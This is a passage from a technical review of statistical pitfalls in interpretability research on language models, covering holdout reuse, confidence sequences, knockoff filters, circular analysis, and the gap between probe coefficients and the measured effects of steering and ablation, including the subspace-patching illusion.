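Splitting also costs power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If a latent chosen in advance has a true effect of 0.3, a test on 100 prompts detects it 85% of the time, but a test on 50 prompts detects it only 56% of the time. A researcher could avoid the split by testing all 16,384 latents on all 100 prompts with a Bonferroni correction. If just one latent has a real effect and the errors are independent, the chances of finding it are:

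| Procedure | True effect 0.4 | True effect 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16,384 latents on 100 prompts, with Bonferroni | 25% | 91% |
| Pick the top 20 on 50 prompts and test them on the other 50, with Bonferroni | 18% | 79% |

So the split is less powerful here, even though it corrects for only 20 tests. But the full correction works only if the researcher can list every candidate in advance, and few can list every combination of layer, latent, label and strength they might have tried. The full correction also requires 1.6 million edited runs. The split needs only 1,000 if the researcher picks the top 20 from unedited activations, although the chance of finding the latent then depends on how well its activations predict its effect.

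Bonferroni intervals can also fall below their stated coverage when the search picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0, all with a standard error of 1. Corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate won. An interval from fresh data has the stated coverage whichever candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues also review methods that reuse the discovery data by conditioning on the selection. Unlike a split, these methods need an exact description of how the researcher chose the candidate. Their intervals can also be extremely wide if the choice was close.

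A held-out set improves the estimate of the selected candidate's effect, but it doesn't help select the best candidate. Berman and colleagues define regret as the gap between the true effect of the best candidate and that of the one selected. Splitting tends to increase regret because the researcher chooses with less data. A researcher who only wants to find the strongest steering latent should therefore use all the prompts to choose it, and needs fresh prompts only to estimate its effect.

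### Going back to the test set

A test set can quickly lose its value if its results influence what the researcher does next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 variables that had no relation to a yes-or-no label. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, and kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a magnitude above one standard error in both sets. The analyst then combined 500 of these variables into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

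Such mild checking causes so much overfitting because many useless variables pass by chance. About 32% of them exceed one standard error in the training set, and about 16% of those also exceed it in the held-out set with the same sign, which leaves around 500 of the 10,000. Each is only weakly related to the label in the held-out set, but the classifier adds up 500 weak relationships that all have the right sign. An interpretability researcher would do something similar by discarding latents whose effects reverse on the test split and then reporting the combined effect of the rest on the same split.

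*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, cites Kaggle's data science competitions as real-world evidence. Entrants adjust their models after seeing scores on one test set, and the organisers compare those scores with scores on another set that they use only once. The comparison often shows significant overfitting to the reused set.

One safeguard is to limit how much the researcher learns from the test set. If it all fits into k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sets of answers, and each leads to some next test. By Dwork and colleagues' argument, if that next test has a false positive rate of β on fresh data, its chance of a false positive here is at most 2^k × β. After three pass-or-fail results, the researcher could keep that chance to at most 5% by using a significance level of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The correction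 is much smaller if the researcher stops at the first failure, because ten results then have only 11 possible patterns instead of 1,024.

Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the held-out data. It returns the training result if that is close to the held-out result, and otherwise returns the held-out result with some random noise. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63% and still allowed the analyst to find a good classifier when 20 variables really did predict the label. But the held-out set had 10,000 examples and the threshold for closeness was 0.04. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.1, sampling noise alone would often exceed such a threshold, so collecting new prompts would be better for a study of that size.

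### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers may also check a test's results before it finishes and stop once they seem clear. This makes an ordinary 95% interval invalid, because each check is another chance to stop on a random high. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, instead uses an interval that remains valid however often they check.

The evaluator first defines the estimand by choosing a distribution of inputs X, a distribution of interventions I and a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score,

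θ = E[Y(X, I)]

and changing any of the three choices changes what the study measures. In one of Asiaee's tests, a compressed image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each of the units it retained had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image. When the chance was 50%, they matched only 69% of the time.

For activation patching, the score is the share of a behaviour that the patch restores. The evaluator runs a clean prompt, a corrupted version of it, and the corrupted version with some activations copied from the clean run. If g measures the behaviour, then

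recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. This clipping keeps the score bounded, as the method's simplest guarantees require, but it can make an inert component look useful. If a patch changes recovery by +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, its average effect is zero but its clipped average is 0.1.

For a single look planned in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for θ with half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed error rate. To permit a look after every sample, Asiaee gives the n-th look an error rate of

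δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

These rates add up to δ, so the chance that at least one interval in the series misses θ is at most δ. Such a series is called a confidence sequence. After 2,000 samples with δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned look.

A second construction gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will average something else. If that mean is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of the means for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

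Asiaee applied both constructions to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The behaviour is preferring "Mary" to "John". Earlier researchers had identified circuits for this task, meaning sets of attention heads, the separate units within each attention block. The table shows how many samples the betting method needed to establish at 95% confidence that average recovery was above each threshold:

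| Heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Samples for 0.90 | Samples for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the Hoeffding sequence, the three largest circuits needed between 1,875 and 1,973 samples to reach 0.90, and no circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000.

The guarantee applies to a circuit chosen beforehand. If a researcher scans K circuits and reports the best one, Asiaee suggests allowing each circuit an error rate of δ/K, or at least stating that the intervals are optimistic. Asiaee also says that the framework solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem, so it can't establish that an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. A circuit of three heads restores about 96% of the behaviour in this test, with a very narrow interval, but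 the model may still use other heads when it isn't patched.

### Using knockoffs instead of a split

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate without setting any data aside. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. Knockoffs imitate the latents' correlations with one another but contain no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide. A real latent that predicts the label no better than its knockoff is probably not informative.

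Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M. The analysis kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Since this step ignores the labels, it doesn't bias the later selection. A logistic regression then predicted the labels from all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. If β_j is the coefficient of latent j and β̃_j is that of its knockoff, the latent's score is

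W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

An uninformative latent is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of scores below −t therefore indicates how many of those above t are there by chance. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave t = 0.158 and selected 129 latents, so at most 11 latents can have had scores of −0.158 or lower.

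The null hypothesis for each latent is that, given the other 511 latents, it adds no information about whether the review is positive. This concerns the label, not the model's output, and Enkhbayar didn't edit any activations. A latent could pass the test even if later layers don't use it. A latent whose ablation would change the output could also fail, because other latents carry the same information. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the label need not imply causal importance.

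Some of the paper's other conclusions are too strong. It treats the 383 unselected latents as noise, but a method with too little statistical power can miss latents that matter. The error guarantee also depends on the knockoffs accurately imitating the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar used normally distributed knockoffs, but the third-ranked latent was zero on 95% of the sentences, so it was not normally distributed.

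### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. A brain scan measures activity at thousands of locations, so researchers may be tempted to pick the locations that respond most to some condition and then test their response in the same data. This is called circular analysis or double dipping. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and coauthors for documenting it in neuroscience.

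Selection is often less obvious than picking the largest effect. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study that reported, "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". It praises the study's openness, because researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months until they lose track of which came first. Choosing a layer or token position after looking at patching effects is the same kind of decision.

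Circular analysis can also come from how cases are selected. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that activity increased in the low-activity group. Noise alone can produce this result, since some neurons were in that group only because their first measurement was unusually low.

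Filtering prompts by whether the model refused them can also make an inert latent seem to affect refusals. Suppose a model samples its answers and refuses each of 200 prompts half the time. A researcher runs the prompts once, keeps the 100 or so that the model refused, ablates an inert latent and reruns them. The refusal rate seems to fall from 100% to about 50%. A held-out set doesn't help if the researcher filters it in the same way. The researcher needs to rerun the filtered prompts without the ablation and use those new answers as the baseline.

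Researchers can also avoid double dipping without independent data. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of autobiographical memory, did so by analysing connections across the whole brain instead of only in regions that had already shown increased activity. The regions where activity increased most were almost absent from the networks it found. The equivalent for a dictionary is the Bonferroni test of all 16,384 latents.

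### Clusters that exist only because someone drew them

Even a clean split can give invalid results. Biologists often measure the activity of many genes in individual cells, group the cells with a clustering algorithm and test whether the groups differ. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated observations from a single population with no real groups. They clustered a training set, assigned each test observation to a cluster based on its three nearest training observations, and compared the cluster means using only the test set. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the p-values were far too small.

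A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose all observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher uses the training set to choose zero as the cutoff between two groups. In the test set, the positive group will have a mean of about 0.8 and the negative group about −0.8. With 50 test observations, the difference of 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.17, so the test will almost always indicate two distinct groups. More test data makes the result look more certain. The cutoff came from the training set, but the researcher used each test observation's value to assign it to a group and then compared the groups on that same value.

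Gao and colleagues solve this by comparing the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. In one of their examples, the cluster means are 4 units apart, and the clusters could be moved as close as 2.8 units without changing the grouping. The test therefore calculates how often a distance of at least 2.8 would reach 4 or more by chance. This assumes normally distributed data with a known variance. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating the variances and correlations from the data involves a trade-off between controlling false positives and detecting real differences.

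Another solution is to split each measurement rather than the set of cells. Gene activity is a count of molecules, so a coin flip can assign each molecule to one of two datasets. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two datasets are independent, and researchers can find clusters in one and test them in the other. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) reports that this controlled false positives in 1,000 simulated Poisson datasets, while a test that assumed normal data did not. When Neufeld and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 real cells of a single type, the p-values were still somewhat too small, probably because the counts didn't quite follow the assumed distribution. The method would be hard to apply to activations, because a model computes them exactly and there is no measurement noise to split.

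Feature testing resembles the clustering problem when a researcher uses activations both to sort the test prompts and to compare the groups. For example, they might learn a "refusal direction" on the discovery split, divide the test prompts into those with high and low projections onto it, and report that the groups have significantly different activations. They would find a difference even if the direction had nothing to do with refusal.

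An experiment that edits the feature and measures the model's output usually avoids this circularity. Every test prompt runs both with and without the edit, so the feature's activation on a prompt doesn't determine the prompt's condition. The later layers also compute the output, so it is a different variable from the activation. If those layers don't use the feature's direction d, removing d doesn't change the output on any prompt, however the researcher found d. The circularity returns if the outcome is a reading of d itself. A probe that measures the projection onto d immediately after its removal will show a drop wherever the projection was positive, whether or not the model's answers change.

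## Do features found from activations predict what interventions do?

Suppose a latent is active on most refused prompts and few answered ones, and the same pattern appears on fresh prompts. Chance selection then can't explain the association, but ablating the latent or steering with it may still barely change refusals. Several 2026 studies examine how often this happens and why.

### Associations, interventions and counterfactuals

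Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level contains associational claims, such as that a latent correlates with refusal. The next contains interventional claims, which are about the effects of edits. The highest contains counterfactual claims about single cases, such as that the model would have refused a particular jailbreak prompt if the latent had been more active. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

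Testing on held-out data doesn't move evidence to a higher level of this hierarchy. Researchers often label a latent by writing a description of the text that activates it, then checking whether the description predicts the latent's activity on held-out text. Joshi and colleagues class this as associational evidence, because it shows that the description fits the latent but doesn't show whether the latent affects the output.

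Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for edits to activations, because a researcher can rerun the jailbreak prompt with the latent clamped and see whether the model refuses. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To learn whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, the researcher would need to know which edit corresponds to recognising harm.

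In a pilot study, the same researchers compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of false claims.

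### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues ask whether associations can at least predict the effects of edits. Their estimand is the intervention attribution,

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how quickly the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. The formula multiplies each entry of the edit by the corresponding entry of the gradient, adds the products and averages the result over prompts. If an edit adds 0.1 to one entry and subtracts 0.2 from another, and the corresponding gradient entries are 3 and 1, the attribution on that prompt is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

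This is a first-order approximation to τ(Δ), the average effect of making the edit. It treats the output as changing linearly near each natural activation, so it should be accurate for small edits and may fail for large ones. A single backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training, gives the whole gradient for a prompt.

### Why more observations may not help

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the second is zero on every natural prompt. The functions F(h) = h₁ and G(h) = h₁ + 5h₂ then give the same output on every natural prompt. If a researcher adds 0.1 to the second entry, the output doesn't change under F but rises by 0.5 under G. Any statistic that uses only natural activations and outputs has the same value in both cases, so the researcher can't use it to predict which result the edit will have, even with more held-out natural prompts.

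Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let V contain all the directions along which natural activations differ. One can add to F a term that depends only on movement perpendicular to V without changing the output on any natural activation. So if the average edit lies even partly outside V, and nothing else restricts the shape of F, the observations are compatible with every value of α, positive or negative.

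The result clearly applies to their own evaluation data. They analyse prompts in groups of at most eleven that share a task, an answer and a length. The activations in a group therefore differ along at most ten directions, in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside those directions.

More varied prompts would cover more directions, and the population of all prompts may cover the entire space. If it does, this proof no longer applies. Prompts from a fixed template would not cover the entire space, because the activations at the template's shared opening words never vary. Even if a finite sample covers every direction, the slope between the sampled points remains uncertain. A researcher with access to the network can avoid the problem by computing the gradient or making the edit.

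### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation and an attribution are on different scales. To compare them, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, which here is a regression of the output on the activation's projection onto the latent's direction at the final token. They multiply the probe's coefficient, β, by the average change that the edit makes to this projection. The result, ρ(Δ), is the effect that the association implies. It differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

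ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, compares the regression slope with the model's average gradient. The omitted-variable term, c, arises when the edit doesn't change everything that normally varies with the probe's input. The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each term accounts for the whole difference. The table adds the actual effect of each edit:

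| Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual effect | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Ablate (subtract x) | −½ | −1 | −½ | e = −½ |

In the first example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

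In the second case, the activation's two entries are always equal, so the first entry predicts the output perfectly. But the output depends only on the second entry, so adding 1 to the first does not change the output. Similarly, a latent that marks harmful requests could have no effect if later layers use only another latent that is active at the same time. Fresh prompts would show the same perfect correlation, because the two latents would still be active together.

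In the third case, ablation changes nothing when the activation is 0. When the activation is 2, the edit is −2 and the slope is 1. The average product of edit and slope is −1, but the probe predicts −½, which is the product of their averages (−1 × ½).

The third example also shows a weakness of attribution. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, so its average effect is −½. The probe predicts this effect exactly, while attribution gives twice the correct value. The decomposition explains why a probe's prediction differs from the first-order effect of an edit, but this is not always why it differs from the real effect. Whether attribution is a better guide in practice is therefore an empirical question.

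### The comparison in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and antonyms, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. They used separate prompts for selection and evaluation, removing ten overlapping prompts from the evaluation set. The main selection method, FDFI, scores how much each latent helps predict the output while accounting for correlations between latents. This gave 756 latent-task pairs with enough data to analyse.

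For these pairs, the median ratio of the attribution to the probe coefficient was 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model. If a coefficient implied that one unit of steering would raise the output by 1, the gradient typically implied a change of 0.03 to 0.05.

Noise in the coefficients could produce such a gap, so the researchers simulated what would happen if the true coefficients equalled the attributions. The median ratio would then have been between 6.7% and 22.6%, and none of the 20,000 simulated medians for any model was as low as the real one. The evidence about individual latents is weaker, because the gap was statistically significant for only 227 of the 756 pairs.

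The researchers also steered with 380 directions that had especially large coefficients. In all 380 cases, the attribution had the right sign and was closer to the real effect than the coefficient was. This is unsurprising, because the steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value, and a gradient should predict such small changes almost by definition. It is more informative that the coefficients were typically between 130 and 400 times as large as the measured effects.

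Ablation is a harder test because it can be a large edit. Here the researchers predicted the effect on each prompt separately, using that prompt's gradient. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task:

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
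| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores worse than a coin toss on sign agreement partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there, even if ablating the latent at earlier tokens changes the answer. Much of the difference in sign agreement therefore comes from using only the final token.

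Probes that average over all positions mostly fix this problem. The share of latents for which the probe's output did not respond to the edit fell from between 9% and 53% to at most 2%. But the new predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of pairs, and they were typically several times too large. Averaging over all positions is therefore not enough for the association to reliably predict the edit's effect.

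The accuracy of the gradient predictions also varied by model. Within a task, their average correlation with the measured effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. They usually got the direction of an effect right but were less reliable about its size.

The researchers planned the small steering steps, the single-latent ablations and the comparison of attributions with coefficients before computing their outcomes. They added the noise simulation, the averaged probes, the larger steering steps and the comparison of selection methods after seeing the aggregate results.

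The Turkish example in the first section was also chosen post hoc. In it, ablating the latent that FDFI ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" by 5.4 percentage points. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised it by only 0.4 points, although that edit was four times as large. The selection rule required a combination of model and task for which attribution had found a more effective set of latents than FDFI, and only one qualified. The example illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

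### Larger edits and the choice of latents

Attribution becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. When the researchers added a displacement equal to a latent's maximum observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for about 95–98% of the FDFI-selected pairs, but its error was more than half the size of the attribution for 4–24% of them. At five times the maximum activation, that share rose to 65–74%.

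The approximation is least reliable at the steering strengths most likely to visibly change the model's answer. Steering at a feature's maximum activation changed the most likely first token of the answer in only 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 30% to 68% at five times the maximum.

The same pattern appears when choosing the best latent for steering. The researchers compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task, using only latents that FDFI had already selected. With small steps, the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit in all 28 combinations. This fell to 16 when the step equalled the latent's maximum activation, and to 5 at five times the maximum. A random choice would pick the best latent in about 3. FDFI's own ranking did no better than chance, picking it in 2 to 4 combinations at every strength. The comparison somewhat favours attribution,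 because the researchers calculated attributions and steering effects on the same prompts.

Their five-fold experiment avoids this by measuring effects on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations tested, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Attribution also did better than FDFI in 23 combinations, but its average advantage of 0.49 standard deviations had a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B. So the experiment doesn't show that every observational method chooses poor latents. It also gives higher scores to larger effects of any kind, so someone who wants to change one behaviour without disturbing others may prefer a different latent.

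### Enriched features and their controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests a more common kind of label, based on the text that activates a feature. The study trains four autoencoders, one on each of two layers in Pythia-160M and two in Pythia-410M, which are small open language models. It splits 1,200 Wikipedia passages, using 60% to train the autoencoders, 20% to interpret their features and 20% to test interventions.

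Each feature's label is the next token whose frequency rises by the largest factor when the feature is active. A feature counts as enriched if that token becomes more than four times as common as usual. The study also tested 16 deliberately meaningless features, including random directions and features that almost never activate, and none was enriched.

The intervention subtracts a feature's contribution from the activation and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. For a feature with label C, the test statistic is

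S = (increase in loss where the next token is C − increase in loss elsewhere) / standard error

Ablation supports the label if S exceeds 1.96 and the loss on C itself increases. Each enriched feature has up to three matched controls from the same layer, which are active about as often and as strongly but have a different label. The study tests these controls on the enriched feature's token.

Ablation supported the labels of 45% of the 405 enriched features that had enough data and a suitable control, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The labels therefore contain information about what the features do. But more than half of the features failed the test, even though they were labeled and tested on separate data.

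Some failures might come from an insensitive test. To check this, the study used positive controls, which should have an effect. It calculated the direction in which the activation most strongly raises the labelled token's score, then ablated that direction. The results varied greatly between models and layers:

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected |
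|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% |

The positive controls are useful only for Pythia-160M. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, ablating them harmed prediction of the labelled token less than it harmed prediction elsewhere in 93% of cases, so they did not work as intended. At layer 16, this happened in 19% of cases. The overall figure of 45% therefore can't be corrected for insensitivity.

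Across the two Pythia-160M layers, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it were equally sensitive to real features, about 44% (0.40/0.90) of the enriched features would be real, and insensitivity would explain only about 4 percentage points of the 60% that the test did not support. Insensitivity could explain more, because the positive controls are directions chosen for their strong effect on the token, while real features may have weaker effects that are harder to detect. The study also used the same score to validate these controls and to count how many the test detected, which may make the test look more sensitive than it is.

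The choice of intervention accounts for more of the shortfall. Activating features where they were normally silent supported 65% of the labels, including those of 100 of the 222 features that had failed under ablation. Perhaps other features carry the same information, so removing one makes little difference while adding it still raises the token's probability. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the labels. However, the activation test had no matched controls, so some of its successes might not be specific to the labelled feature. Some of the other 30% may have failed because they fitted only the articles used for interpretation, since the splits contained different articles.

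The percentages also depend on decisions made after a first run. In that run, which followed the original plan, the tests supported 46% of features and 7% of controls. The researchers then introduced the three-way split, changed how they defined a label and ablated features, and excluded features whose token was too rare in the test data. Counting the excluded features as failures would reduce the final 45% to 31%. The advantage over controls appeared in all four model-layer combinations both times, so it is more dependable than any single estimate of the success rate.

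### Latents that match a feature but never activate

Sometimes a latent fails an intervention test because it is never active when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 possible features into an eight-dimensional activation and learns to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on these activations and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction. By a common standard, a feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the decoder direction is at least 0.90.

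A matched latent counted as causally inert if it was never active on 500 inputs that contained only its feature. Ablating such a latent does nothing, because its value is already zero. In a rerun with controlled randomness, a good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were inert. A poorer autoencoder, which kept more latents active at once, recovered 18, with three inert matches. Some inert matches had cosine similarities above 0.999.

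For recovered features in this toy network, the 9% and 17% from the rerun are better estimates than the abstract's much higher figure of up to 77% inert among features that pass the 0.90 standard. The 77% comes from the original run of the poorer autoencoder, where 17 of all 22 matched latents were inert. Only about 11% of the features passed the standard in that run, so most of the 17 had not been recovered.

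The good autoencoder has inert matches because the network stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, d and −d, and the autoencoder learned one latent with direction d for both. Ignoring the sign, d matches each feature almost perfectly. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the latent is active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Ablating it removes feature 1 and has no effect on feature 8.

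Steering can still work through the same latent. Subtracting d from the activation adds feature 8, even though the latent was never active for it. In five such pairs, steering affected the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it affected the others on average, while ablation did nothing. Whether a researcher concludes that a latent has no causal role can therefore depend on which intervention they tried.

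Bal concludes that only an intervention can distinguish a working latent from one that only has a matching decoder direction. But Bal identified the inert latents by recording whether they were active when the feature was present, which doesn't require an intervention. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against judging latents by their decoder directions alone than against using activations. An intervention is still necessary to learn whether an active latent affects the output.

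It is unclear how common inert matches are in real language models. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal looked for latents matching 83 concepts and recovered seven, one of which was inert.

### Shortlisting features before editing them

Observational scores can still help researchers find candidates, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In the null-controls study, enriched features were about 90 times as likely as matched controls to pass the ablation test. Enrichment is therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

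Researchers can also measure an intervention's effect directly in a white-box model, one whose weights and activations they can access. Testing every latent this way may take too much compute. The Gemma-2-9B dictionary has 131,072 latents, so ablating them one at a time on the 1,755 evaluation prompts would take 230 million runs. One backward pass per prompt gives first-order estimates of all the latents' effects.

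Those estimates are also vulnerable to chance selection, so the researcher should calculate them on the discovery split. They can then run the actual edit, at its intended strength, on the test split. This measures the edit's effect, although the researcher may still attribute that effect to the wrong feature.

A shortlist based only on gradients can miss useful latents. Suppose the output is h², where h is a latent's activation. At h = 0 the gradient is zero, but adding 3 to h raises the output by 9. A latent with a strong observational association may therefore be worth testing directly even if its attribution is small.

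## Can a held-out effect be credited to the wrong feature?

Suppose a researcher decides, before opening the test split, to clamp a latent labelled "refusal" to a chosen value. On the test prompts, the edit raises the refusal rate from 40% to 70%. The researcher now has a sound estimate of τ(Δ), the average effect of this edit on this population of prompts. But the label doesn't appear in the formula for τ(Δ), so the estimate would be the same if the researcher had called the latent "danger" or "formality". The estimate also doesn't establish how the unedited model arrives at its refusals.

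To credit the 30 points to the concept of refusal, the researcher has to assume that the edit changes that concept and nothing else that affects the output. Crediting them to the model's own mechanism requires assuming that the unedited model uses the same route as the edited one. More test prompts may not help check either assumption, because a wrong explanation can fit new prompts as well as the old ones.

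### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the best-known case. The three-number patching example in the first section is based on it, but two numbers are enough to show how it works.

Suppose a layer's activation is (x, y) and later layers use only y. On natural prompts, x is 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while y is always 0, so this layer does not pass the concept on. Makelov and colleagues would call the x direction causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output, and the y direction dormant, because changing it could affect the output but it never varies on natural prompts.

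Now patch from prompt A, which has the concept, into prompt B, which does not, along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the two activations onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 v, which is (1, 1):

| Patched from A into B | New activation on B | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
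| The direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only patching along the combined direction changes the output. The difference in x determines the size of the patch, which changes y by half of that difference. If v makes an angle α with the x axis, y changes by 2 sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. An algorithm searching for the direction with the strongest effect will therefore tend to select an equal mixture of x and y. The patch also works on every new pair of prompts, because x and y behave the same way in them.

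Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. They used the task from Asiaee's circuit experiments, in which the model completes a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. To do this, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this information with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They searched the residual stream just after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which an earlier study had found made no significant contribution to the task.

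Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A score above 100% means the patch reverses the average preference.

| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
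| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden entries but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. In the residual stream, the researchers treated a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Removing the disconnected component of the direction learned there made little difference.

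Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were absent from training. The effect was even stronger when the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. Removing the disconnected component or patching the whole layer can reveal this problem, but a held-out test can't.

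### What the reply disputed

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that natural activations will usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and that this is simply a fact about the geometry of representations. It also argues that the test for illusions rejects good explanations.

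One example is a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output equals the input, and the third entry carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected component, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail.

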